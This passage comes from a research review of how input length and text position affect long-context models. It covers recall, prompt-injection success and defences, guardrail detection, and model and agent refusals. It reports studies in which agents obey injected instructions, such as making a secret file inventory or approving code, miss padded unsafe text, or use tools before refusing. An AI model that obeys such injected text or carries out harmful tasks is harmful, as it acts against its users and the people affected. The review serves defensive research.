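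*Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers are much slower than attention to learn recall beyond a few hundred tokens, and predicts that even much longer training won't let them replace attention over very long contexts. The two papers are compatible, since success at 2,000 tokens doesn't show that the same training would work at a million.

Hybrids avoid much of the problem by keeping some softmax layers. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), the linear layers built the query and the softmax layers used it to retrieve facts. Retrieval therefore still depends on softmax attention, which remains subject to dilution and the causal mask. Any preference the linear layers have for recent text could also affect which facts the query matches.

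### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 KDA layers and 24 global attention layers, which can attend to the entire input. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* places the global layers at every fourth position up to layer 92, with one more at layer 93. The global layers compress the keys and values they store and gate their output. If the compressed entries have 512 numbers each, K3 needs about 24 GiB of cache for a million tokens, while a model with ordinary attention in every layer would need about 2.5 TiB.

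K3 has no position encodings. It gets information about order from the causal mask and the decay in its KDA layers, so it has no rotary angles to rescale for longer inputs. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on Moonshot's technical report, describes four training stages that lengthened inputs from 8,000 tokens to 1 million. K3 therefore avoids the problem that caused the largest losses in the ungated model tested by Qiu and colleagues.

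This removes one possible source of uneven recall but leaves others. The global layers are still subject to dilution, and their causal mask favors early text, while decay in the KDA layers favors late text. We can't predict from the design which effect will be stronger.

Moonshot's results don't show whether K3's attention design evens out recall. K3 scored 74.7% on AA-LCR, compared with 74.3% for GPT-5.5, 73.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0% for Claude Fable 5. These differences are well within the test's margin of error, and the test's inputs fill only about a tenth of K3's window.

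Moonshot AI also tested K3 on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web. K3 scored 91.2% when the software condensed its working text after 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% with the full million-token window and no condensing. This suggests that a long, cluttered history did little harm overall. But Moonshot didn't control where the evidence appeared, and some questions may have used much less than the full window.

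Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), credits the gated layers with more selective attention but gives no figures for attention sinks or recall by depth. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* found large gaps in the earlier Kimi-K2.6, but its tests predate K3's release.

SinkProbe sets out a plan to test K3 at seven context lengths, from 4,000 tokens to 1 million, with criteria fixed in advance. The positional problem will count as solved only if the recency gap is within five points and recall in the middle is within ten points of recall at the end. The test will measure sinks only in the 24 global layers, because linear layers don't divide a fixed total of attention among tokens.

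The results may not apply to K3.1 Pro, the newest version. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, this November release keeps the KDA layers, but each global layer now selects up to 2,048 positions for each new token, or 0.2% of a full window. This reduces dilution, but the model can now miss a fact because its global layers fail to select it, as in the designs of the previous section.

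### Hybrids and linear models tested by depth

*Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) gives the most complete results by depth for a hybrid. It tested a model that combines full attention with layers that summarize distant text, placing a single needle at depths from 0% to 100% in inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Retrieval was nearly perfect at every depth, with a slight dip at 128,000 tokens. But the model has no linear layers, and retrieving a single needle is an easy test.

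The report also includes a hybrid with linear attention, but gives only its average scores on RULER tasks. At 128,000 tokens, this model scored 99.38% on a task that requires finding several needles, compared with 95.62% for full attention. With an average this high, recall can't vary much by position. If the needles were spread evenly over eleven depths, recall at the worst depth would be at least 93%. The scores are consistent with a test of about 160 answers, of which the linear hybrid missed one and full attention missed seven, so the hybrid's lead could be due to chance.

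The evidence is less clear for models without full attention. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports better recall of early and late items than of those in the middle, so a recurrent state does not simply lose its oldest contents first.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) measures recall by depth at 16,000 tokens for softmax models, Gated DeltaNet and a new design called LEMA, which stores keys and values in dictionaries. The test is RULER's easiest needle task, which places the needle in repetitive filler. The filler stops changing LEMA's dictionaries after at most 21 repetitions, so adding more of it before or after the needle can't affect the answer. LEMA's recall on this test would therefore be almost the same at every depth, even if it couldn't find the same fact in ordinary prose, where each new sentence can add to the dictionaries.

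## How do position and length affect prompt injection and its defences?

Injected instructions usually work better late in a document than at its start. Adding harmless text makes little difference to an undefended model, but it can disable defences that work on short inputs. For agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps), the kind of file or message that holds the instruction seems to matter more than when the agent reads it.

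### Position within one document

The most direct evidence comes from LongPIBench, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2026. (The similarly named recall benchmark, LongPiBench, is a separate project.) It covers four tasks: reviewing a research paper, screening a resume, reviewing a code change and summarizing an email thread. Each task has 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones, and inputs range from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The attacker wants a high rating for the paper, a "qualified" verdict for the candidate, approval of the code or a particular link in the email summary.

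To test position, the researchers put injected text that claims to come from someone in authority at the front, middle or end of each synthetic document. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, with no defence. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Resume screening | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email summary | 62 | 71 | 70 |
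| Code review | 53 | 85 | 87 |

With 100 documents per task, the sampling error on each figure is up to 9.6 points. The 34-point rise in code review is far too large to be noise. The rise in paper review is probably real, since chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time, but the rise in email could easily be chance. The attack always worked in resume screening, so that task can't show an effect of position, and neither can a needle test that is too easy.

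Moving the injected text also changed what surrounded it. In a resume, "front" meant the education section and "end" meant a footnote. In an email thread, "middle" meant the middle of an attachment. A model may treat an instruction in a footnote differently from one in an education section even at the same depth, so these figures don't isolate the effect of position.

In code review, injected text works about as well in the middle as at the end, so the curve is not U-shaped, even though recall is often weakest in the middle. In Zehle and Aßenmacher's test, the same Llama model also did worst with early text, but its recall kept improving from the middle to the end. The inputs differ too much for a close comparison, but these results don't justify using a recall curve in place of an injection curve.

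Liu and colleagues suggest that the legitimate instructions at the start are less likely to override injected text that comes much later. This would explain why the attack success rate levels off. Injected text at the front of the document comes soon after the user's instructions, but text in the middle is already thousands of tokens away, so moving it further may add little.

Late instructions do not always have the advantage, because changing an injected instruction's format can reverse the effect of its position. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, asked a coding agent to explain software projects and put an instruction in each project's README, the file that introduces it. When the agent read a plainly written instruction, it obeyed 8% of the time at the beginning of the file, 4% in the middle and 2% at the end.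 With the instruction in a different format, the figures were 6%, 7% and 20%. The researchers think that by the end of the file, the agent had come to treat plain text as documentation, while the other format made the instruction look more authoritative.

### Harmless text and failing defences

Liu and colleagues also tested length separately. They kept the paper, the attack and the model the same and gave the model only the abstract, the abstract and two other sections, or the full paper. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, with no defence and with three of the six defences they tested:

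| Text in the input | No defence | SecInfer | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92 | 92 | 13 | 0 |
| Abstract and two sections | 93 | 93 | 19 | 2 |
| Full paper | 98 | 91 | 45 | 78 |

PromptLocate tries to find the injected passage so that the software can delete it before the model reads the document. MetaSecAlign 8B is Llama-3.1-8B with extra training to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Both worked well on an abstract but much less well on a full paper, even though the added text was harmless.

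The full-paper figures may be wrong, because in all seven conditions, including those left out of the table, they match the averages over all four tasks in the study's main defence results. For paper review alone, the main results are 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B. If the averages ended up in the length comparison by mistake, harmless text weakened both defences even more than the table suggests.

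Comparisons between benchmarks can exaggerate the effect of length, as the results for SecInfer show. This defence, which uses extra computation while the model answers, let through at most 1% of attacks on three older benchmarks with short inputs, but 91% on LongPIBench. The cause must be something other than long documents, perhaps the new attack or the new task, because SecInfer also let through 92% when the model read only an abstract.

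PromptLocate's difficulty seems to be finding the injected passage rather than noticing the attack. Its first stage, a detector called DataSentinel, flagged every paper in the main tests, both attacked and clean. The attacks that succeeded must therefore have survived the second stage, when PromptLocate has to pick out a few hostile sentences from a whole paper.

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, ran a second controlled test of length. They took 694 short passages, each with a question and an injected instruction, and had a language model write long additions before and after the sentence with the answer. The long versions averaged about 4,900 tokens. These are the attack success rates, in percent, averaged over five types of attack:

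| Defence | Llama-3.1-70B, short | Llama-3.1-70B, long | Qwen3-30B, short | Qwen3-30B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 76 | 76 | 73 |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in the text | 43 | 81 | 71 | 71 |
| Warning about malicious content | 51 | 80 | 65 | 59 |
| User's task repeated after the text | 29 | 25 | 33 | 28 |

The reminder and the warning gave the Llama model some protection in short inputs and none in long ones, but neither defence got noticeably worse on the Qwen model. Without a defence, the rates changed by only a few points, and in opposite directions for the two models.

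Phan and colleagues attribute the failures on Llama to dilution, since a short reminder makes up a smaller share of a longer input. But repeating the user's task is also a short addition, and it worked as well in long inputs as in short ones. Position may explain the difference, because the reminder comes before the text and gets further from the answer as the text grows, while the repeated task stays at the end. The two defences also tell the model different things, so a direct test of position would put the same reminder after the text.

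Liu and colleagues say that their length test can't separate dilution from position either, and that doing so would require looking inside the model. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) demonstrates a suitable method, which is to alter a model's internal vectors at chosen points in an agent's run. Altering them at the injected text, or just before the agent acted, lowered attack success by 50 to 56 points, while altering them at a random token changed it by about one point. Repeating these measurements with the same injection in short and long inputs could show where a defence stops working.

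### Detectors, false alarms and misses

Some systems use a separate detector to look for injected instructions before the main model acts. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them. The table gives the range of error rates over the four tasks with synthetic documents, in percent:

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, known-answer detection | 100 | 0 |
| DataSentinel | 54–100 | 0–14 |
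| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95 | 0–5 |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43 | 0–21 |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4 | 37–98 |
| PIShield | 0 | 13–85 |
| DeBERTa, embedding vectors | 0 | 100 |

Two detectors flagged every document and two flagged none, so those four could not distinguish attacks from clean documents. Attention Tracker had the best balance between false alarms and missed attacks, but it would still be hard to use. On code review, it flagged 23% of clean documents and missed 19% of attacks. If one code change in a thousand contained an attack, it would raise about 280 false alarms for every attack it caught.

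An obvious remedy is to split a document into segments, check each one separately and reject the document if any segment looks suspicious. Liu and colleagues found that shorter segments reduced misses but raised more false alarms, and no detector reached a good balance at any segment size. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. If a detector wrongly flags a proportion f of clean segments, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a clean document of n segments is

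1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1%, a document of 20 segments has an 18% chance of a false alarm. For an input of 128,000 tokens, which contains 256 segments of 500 tokens, the chance is 92%. To keep that chance at 5%, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one clean segment in 5,000. Errors in neighboring segments are probably not independent, which would make the real chances of a false alarm somewhat lower, but long inputs still need a far more accurate detector than short ones.

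Prompt injection detectors can also have positional weaknesses. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) trained separate detectors on examples with the injection always at the start, in the middle or at the end. Each detector did well at the position it was trained on and much worse at the others, although training on the middle generalised best.

A detector of this kind could reverse the pattern in LongPIBench's code reviews. If it caught 50% of injections at the front and 90% at the end, independently of whether the model would obey them, attacks would succeed about 27% of the time at the front and 9% at the end.

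### Steps, fields and surfaces

An agent collects text from emails, files and web pages as it works, so the position of an injected instruction can mean the step at which the agent reads it, its place within one file or message, or the type of source that contains it, which researchers call the surface.

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, studied the first two. Their benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 simulated software environments, averaging almost 16 steps each. Attacks worked better when the agent could encounter the injected text at an early step, and when the text was in the last field of a tool's response, such as the final entry of a database record. Agents also obeyed injected text more often in free-form responses than in structured ones.

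In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the injection surface. They built 30 tasks in coding, office work and general tool use, and put the same injected text on each of 36 surfaces. They counted only runs in which the agent had read the text, so a low attack success rate means that the agent usually read it and didn't comply.

In the coding tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.4 followed instructions in documentation (README or to-do files) 2.6 times as often as instructions in code or data files. It followed an instruction to make a secret inventory of files 86% of the time when the instruction was in a README, 61% in a to-do file, 30% in a data file and 19% in a code file. But it followed an instruction to write a discriminatory selection function 10% of the time when the instruction was in a code file, and never when it was in a README. The riskiest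 location therefore depends on the instruction. The agent seems more likely to follow a request that looks normal for the type of file it appears in.

Position within a surface had a smaller effect. With GPT-4o in the tool-use tasks, attacks succeeded 40% of the time at the start and in the middle and 51% at the end. With GPT-5.4 in the coding tasks, success rates at the three positions differed by at most two percentage points. In the office tasks, success rose from 2% at the start to 6% at the end. These results agree with ToolHazard's finding about later fields and, broadly, with LongPIBench.

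The studies seem to disagree about whether it matters when an agent reads an injection. Guo and colleagues tested every possible reading order of the four surfaces in one office task, using 1,440 runs. Attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the injected surface first, 3.5% when it came second, 5.4% third and 4.9% last. These differences are within the margin of error, so they conclude that reading order matters little.

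Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Mou and colleagues compared the earliest place where an attacker could leave text with later or random places, and those places are often different surfaces. Guo and colleagues rotated every surface through every place in the order, which separates the effect of position from that of surface. But attacks rarely succeeded in their test, so it could have missed a sizable effect. A rate of 6.8% is nearly twice 3.5%, and the same ratio would be obvious in ToolHazard, where many attacks succeed more than 40% of the time. Success rates in the 1,440 runs didn't differ much between surfaces either, ranging from 1.4% to 6.9%. The evidence for a strong surface effect comes mainly from the coding tasks.

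Early text also has a better chance of being read at all. Day and colleagues separate the two parts of a successful attack:

success rate = share of runs in which the agent reads the text × share of those in which it obeys

Attacks succeeded 38% of the time when the instructions were in source files two folders deep in a project, where most of the code was. The rate fell to 24% at three folders deep and 8.5% at four. Much of the decline occurred because the agent opened the deeper files less often. The advantage of early injections in ToolHazard may have a similar cause, since an agent can finish or go off course before it reaches a later step. Text it reads early also has more steps left in which to influence it.

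The success of a prompt injection can depend heavily on where it appears on a site. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked three open models to check whether a job candidate could work in the European Union, using a copy of a professional networking site. Injected text succeeded 4% of the time in a random post, 9% in a post by the candidate, 29% in the recommendations and 52% in the "About" section of the candidate's profile. Candidates state their right to work in the "About" section, so the agent had to read it closely. Injections in the random post may have failed only because the agent paid no attention to the post, so the test doesn't separate whether an agent reads an injection from whether it obeys it.

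Longer agent tasks made attacks less successful, unlike the longer documents in LongPIBench. In the coding tests by Guo and colleagues, attacks succeeded 24% of the time when the agent had one job, 12% with two or three, and 11% with four or five. These agents had no added defence that the extra material could weaken. The extra jobs may instead have drawn the agent's attention away from the injected instruction. LongPIBench was unlikely to show a similar decline, because its undefended attacks already succeeded more than 90% of the time on an abstract.

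The length of the file containing the instruction had no clear effect in the same coding tests. Success was slightly lower in longer files, but 15 files were too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

### Newer models and longer inputs

Results for newer models depend heavily on the attack. On LongPIBench, GPT-5.6 gave the attacker's preferred result 61% of the time on average, compared with 8% when the documents contained no injected text. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the same model followed the injected instructions less than 1% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed them at most 2.6% of the time.

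The attackers' goals probably explain much of this difference. Most LongPIBench attacks try to influence a judgment the user has asked for, such as a paper's rating, and a model may treat claims about the paper as relevant evidence. Guo and colleagues used instructions that called for actions the user had not requested, such as deleting files or sending money, which are easier to recognize as suspicious.

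A low attack success rate with one fixed injection text is also weak evidence of safety. Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write injections against GPT-4o, then tried its injections on GPT-5.4. These succeeded in 33% of 30 tests, while three standard attacks in the same places never succeeded. In ToolHazard, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded between 1% and 59% of the time, depending on the type of attack.

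The effect of position is hard to measure in a model that almost never follows injected instructions. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), GPT-4o-mini followed 12 of 20 injections at the first step of a task, while a Claude Haiku model followed none of 20 at each of five steps. Haiku's results show only that this attack failed at every step tested, not that position has no effect.

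None of these experiments sets the input length at 128,000 tokens or more. The two controlled length tests use a research paper and passages of about 4,900 tokens, and the agent studies vary the number of steps or jobs instead of the number of tokens. Extrapolating from them to longer inputs would be risky because defences can fail abruptly. In the LongPIBench length test, MetaSecAlign 8B let through only 2% of attacks with an abstract and two sections but 78% with the full paper, so a developer who tested only the shorter input would have seen almost no problem.

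## Do refusals and safety filters hold up in long inputs?

Guardrails miss much more unsafe text when a lot of harmless text surrounds it, mainly because of dilution. Models' own refusals are harder to predict. Most models rarely carry out harmful requests stated openly in a 64,000-token input, but long padding makes some agents refuse less often and others more often.

### Separating dilution from length

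*LongGuard* is the most thorough study of guardrails in long inputs. It uses short passages labeled safe or unsafe in 17 existing safety benchmarks to build two test sets, with inputs ranging from 256 words to 32,768 words (roughly 44,000 tokens). In the first set, neutral text from Wikipedia surrounds each passage, so the passage is more diluted in longer inputs. In the second, an unsafe passage repeats until it fills the input, so the input gets longer but the unsafe text isn't diluted.

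The table shows the percentage of unsafe inputs that the guardrails detected, averaged over 13 models. (The study counts 15 guardrails because it tests two of the models in both a strict and a loose setting.)

| Test set | 256 words | 32,768 words | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage in neutral text | 76.0 | 25.1 | 50.9 |
| Unsafe passage repeated | 85.4 | 67.5 | 17.9 |

If length alone were responsible, detection would have fallen by similar amounts in both sets. The guardrails wrongly flagged about 14% of safe inputs at both 256 and 32,768 words. An unsafe input was therefore more than five times as likely as a safe one to be flagged at the shorter length, but less than twice as likely at the longer one.

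The comparison doesn't completely isolate dilution. A repeated passage appears at every depth, including the start and end, so the second set also removes any disadvantage of being in the middle. In a second experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by leaving the unsafe passage in place and masking the neutral text, so that six guardrails could attend only to the passage and the standard text around the input. In inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

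When the guardrails received only a similar amount of neutral text, they still flagged 24.0% of the inputs, so some of the apparent detections in long inputs are probably correct only by chance.

Measurements inside the six guardrails also point to dilution. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the unsafe passage's share of attention when the guardrails made their decision fell by a factor of three to five. This drop is much smaller than the 128-fold increase in length, so the guardrails partly compensated for the added text. Attention to the passage did not fall in the repeated set.

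Individual guardrails differed greatly:

| Guardrail | Unsafe detected, 256 words (%) | Unsafe detected, 4,096 words (%) | Unsafe detected, 32,768 words (%) | Safe flagged, 32,768 words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 | 20.1 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9 | 80.0 | 33.5 | 4.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 | 1.8 |
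| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 43.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Results on short inputs are a poor guide to results on long ones. WildGuard detected slightly more unsafe text than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words but almost none at 32,768. This failure is partly due to format, because 40% of its replies to the longest inputs contained no readable verdict, and the study counts those as wrong. A system that blocked every input that got no readable verdict would catch more unsafe text than the table shows, with no more false alarms.

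Detection also declined with filler other than Wikipedia text. The average across six guardrails fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was real conversations, computer code or Chinese text. Detection was about two to four points higher when the filler was on the same topic as the unsafe passage than when it was unrelated.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found a similar weakness in guardrails that receive retrieved documents alongside a user's query. Adding the documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on queries and 8.4% on responses, and most changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. OpenAI's open-weight models were more robust than the Llama Guard family on queries, which agrees with the ranking in the table.

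### Detection by position

The researchers behind *LongGuard* placed each passage at five depths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. They then subtracted average detection at the three middle depths from average detection at the two ends. The differences, in percentage points, were:

| Text the guardrail checks | 256 words | 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 6.7 | 30.9 |
| Model's response | 0.1 | 17.9 |

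Position made little difference in short inputs but a large difference in long ones, as we would expect if dilution amplifies a small positional bias.

At 32,768 words, the difference averaged over prompts and responses shrank from 24.4 points to 17.1 because detection at the very end of prompts dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%, not because detection in the middle improved. The researchers think unreadable replies contributed to the drop.

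Guardrails detected unsafe content in prompts better when it was at the start or end than in the middle. In responses, they detected it best at the start, and no better at the end than in the middle. The researchers suggest that guardrails detect unsafe responses mainly from the opening words. If so, a response that starts harmlessly and becomes unsafe later is more likely to get through.

At 8,192 and 16,384 words, position affected some models much more than others. Detection was 44 points lower in the middle than at the ends for NemotronReasoning-4B, and about 38 points lower for both GuardReasoner-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and PolyGuard were fairly even across depths. WildGuard and ShieldGemma were also even, but only because they detected almost nothing at any depth.

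### Checking chunks and sharpening attention

The study tests two remedies that need no further training. The simpler one splits the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, checks each chunk separately and flags the whole input if any chunk looks unsafe. An unsafe passage then makes up a much larger share of the text the guardrail reads at once.

The other remedy changes the guardrail's attention. The researchers first identified the heads that attended most selectively to unsafe passages across all lengths. They then divided the attention scores in up to 10% of heads by a number τ between 0 and 1 before the softmax. Setting τ = 0.5 doubles every gap between scores. If an unsafe token scored 5 points above 32,767 others with equal scores, its share of the head's attention would rise from 0.5% to 40%. An irrelevant token with a high score would also gain attention, so the method works only if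 the chosen heads already rank unsafe text highly.

The best settings vary with length, so the researchers built a table for choosing them by the input's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. The guardrail first checks the whole input as usual. If it finds the input unsafe, that verdict stands. Otherwise, the researchers apply the remedy.

The researchers tested six guardrails on their own data, two sets of long attack prompts and two sets of long responses. Where a set contained both safe and unsafe inputs, they used the F1 score, which falls if a guardrail either misses unsafe inputs or raises false alarms:

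F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall here is the share of unsafe inputs detected, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The attack sets contain only unsafe prompts, so their scores are simply the percentage detected. All scores are averages over the six guardrails:

| Test set | No remedy | Chunks | Sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral-text set (F1) | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
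| Attack prompts, first set (detected) | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Attack prompts, second set (detected) | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Long responses, first set (F1) | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long responses, second set (F1) | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

Checking the input in chunks removed most of the decline with length. On the neutral-text set, F1 fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768 words without a remedy, but only from 85.0 to 79.4 with chunks.

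Checking chunks helped weak guardrails most. It raised NemotronGuardV3's average score by 40 points, but raised Qwen3Guard's by less than 2 and did not improve PolyGuard's. Some of the improvement came from getting readable verdicts. YuFeng-XGuard detected only 10.6% of the first set of attack prompts because 88.1% of its replies were unreadable, and checking chunks raised its detection rate to 100%.

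Both remedies increased false positives on the neutral-text set, where the share of safe inputs flagged rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunks and to 21.9% with sharpened attention. At 32,768 words, the guardrail also had to process 2.9 times as many tokens with chunks and 1.8 times as many with sharpening. Sharpening requires access to the model's internal computation, so customers can't apply it to a guardrail they reach only through an API.

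As with the injection detectors, more chunks mean more false alarms. With 512-word chunks and no other adjustment, the guardrails flagged 14% of safe inputs at 256 words and 35% at 32,768. With 64-word chunks, the figures were 22% and 75%. The false-alarm rate could be higher in practice, because the researchers had removed any Wikipedia text that a group of guardrails flagged as unsafe, and real documents wouldn't be filtered this way.

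When a guardrail checks a long input in chunks, it processes each chunk without the surrounding text, as happens with UNREAL's separately encoded chunks. It may then fail to detect that a newspaper is only quoting an insult, or miss harm that is clear only when two distant passages are read together.

### General models as moderators

Some services ask an ordinary language model to find harmful text instead of using a dedicated guardrail. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on this task in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. Each model received a numbered list of sentences, mostly from social media, and had to return the numbers of the toxic, offensive or hateful ones. The researchers repeated each condition 128 times with different sentences.

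When harmless sentences were added to a fixed number of harmful ones, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. This test can't separate dilution from length because adding harmless sentences changes both. In another test, with list length fixed, the models found a larger fraction of the harmful sentences when those sentences made up more of the list. With the proportion of harmful sentences fixed, the models found a smaller fraction of them in longer lists, so length also mattered. But longer lists also contained more harmful sentences to report, which makes the task harder even for a model that reads every sentence equally well.

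The models often flagged roughly the right number of sentences, but some were the wrong ones. An operator who checked only the proportion of flagged text could therefore think the moderation was working well.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested the effect of position by putting all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of a 1,500-token list, where they made up a quarter of the text. Detection was generally best in the first third and worst in the last, although Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the three datasets. The weakness at the end differs from *LongGuard*'s results for prompts. One possible reason is that a model listing sentence numbers in order will miss harmful sentences near the end if it stops too early, whereas a guardrail gives one verdict on the whole text.

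### Refusals in long documents

Models can also refuse harmful requests themselves, separately from any safety filter. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 15 models avoided fulfilling such requests. When the request was stated openly, the average was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Most models stayed above 90%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55% at the longest length.

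These figures somewhat overstate the models' safety. The researchers counted a response as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the request, so partly harmful answers counted as safe, as did answers from models that overlooked the request.

Fu and colleagues also varied the position of the relevant text in 16,000-token inputs, and GPT-oss-120b was about equally safe wherever the text appeared. The model had to infer the requests in this test and often failed to refuse them, so the similar results across positions aren't due to the test being too easy. They come from one model, though, and may not apply to openly stated requests.

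An older benchmark found much larger losses. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, paired 1,543 risky requests with documents averaging 5,424 words and tested 16 models, all now outdated. They put the request before the document in one trial and after it in another, and counted a case as safe only if both responses were safe. Without a document, the model needed to respond safely only once. This alone would lower the score, as the last column shows by squaring the score for the request alone:

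| Model | Request alone (% safe) | With a document (% safe in both trials) | Expected from two independent trials (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 55.1 |

The stricter rule could explain most of the decline for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not for Llama-3.1-8B. The documents also covered the same subject as the requests, and Lu and colleagues found that related text made responses less safe. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the decline came from length.

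### Refusals by agents

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and matching harmless ones that agents carry out with simulated tools. It added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding to the inputs, up to the limit of each model's window.

With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. Its abstract gives about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while its results section gives about 40%. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the input approached the limit of its context window, then rose.

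A lower refusal rate did not necessarily mean more harm, because a model could also become less able to complete tasks. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless ones. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so its extra refusals may reflect confusion more than caution. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying because, with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less and did slightly better on harmful tasks.

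The GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast agents got worse at harmful tasks more quickly when the padding came after the task description than when it came before. Hadeliya and colleagues attribute this to the greater distance between the instructions and the agent's actions. They don't report refusal rates for the two positions, so the result doesn't show whether padding after the task weakens refusals.

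Some refusals also came too late. In a small share of cases, an agent used one or more tools before refusing, and for Grok 4 Fast this share grew as inputs got longer. Refusing at that point can't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

Long conversations can weaken refusals in a different way, because a user can keep applying pressure. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), almost all of the models' responses were safe at first, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh turn with a persistent adversarial user. Later in the conversations, the models' responses remained less safe than the user's messages, so the latest message alone can't explain the decline. The researchers don't attribute the decline to the accumulated text alone either, and a long conversation with a hostile user is a very different test from a long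 harmless document.

### Which factor matters for which component

Dilution is the main risk for guardrails, and position makes it worse. *LongGuard*'s averages imply that at 32,768 words, guardrails detect roughly 35% of unsafe passages at the ends of the input and 18% in the middle. Even at the ends, they miss about two passages in three, compared with about one in five at 256 words. Length alone has a smaller effect, as the repeated passages show.

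Refusals seem less vulnerable to dilution than guardrails are, at least when a request is stated openly. A model has to attend to a harmful request to carry it out, so dilution that hides the request also makes the model less likely to fulfill it. A guardrail that misses an unsafe passage, however, usually returns a verdict of "safe". For agents, longer inputs can make refusals more or less frequent, so developers need to test each model separately. None of these refusal studies varies dilution and length independently.

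The position of safety text in a long input can greatly affect how well it works. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) added one fixed example of safe behavior to long attack prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. One type of attack succeeded 43% to 51% of the time when the example was in the middle, but only about 4% of the time when it was at the end, after the harmful request. Similarly, repeating the user's task after a long document protected against prompt injection better than putting a warning before the document. A safety rule that appears only at the start of a long input may therefore need repeating just before the model answers.

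## What must a security model assume at 128,000 tokens and beyond?

For inputs of 128,000 tokens or more, a security model should assume that an attacker can choose where hostile text appears and how much harmless text surrounds it. It should also assume that some hostile text will get past every filter. The most important protections therefore shouldn't depend on how well a language model reads a long input.

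A security model states what a system protects, what an attacker can do and what the defender relies on. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives one for agents. The defender trusts the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the agent's tools. The attacker can tamper with data that the tools fetch from untrusted sources, and can observe the effects of some of the agent's actions. The system has to keep confidential data from leaking and prevent untrusted text from causing harmful actions.

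The company assistant described earlier has a standing rule against sending customer records outside the firm. A supplier who submits a 60-page proposal controls every word of it. The defender relies on the rule, the model's training and perhaps a guardrail, all of which may have worked well in tests on short inputs.

### Assumptions that long inputs break

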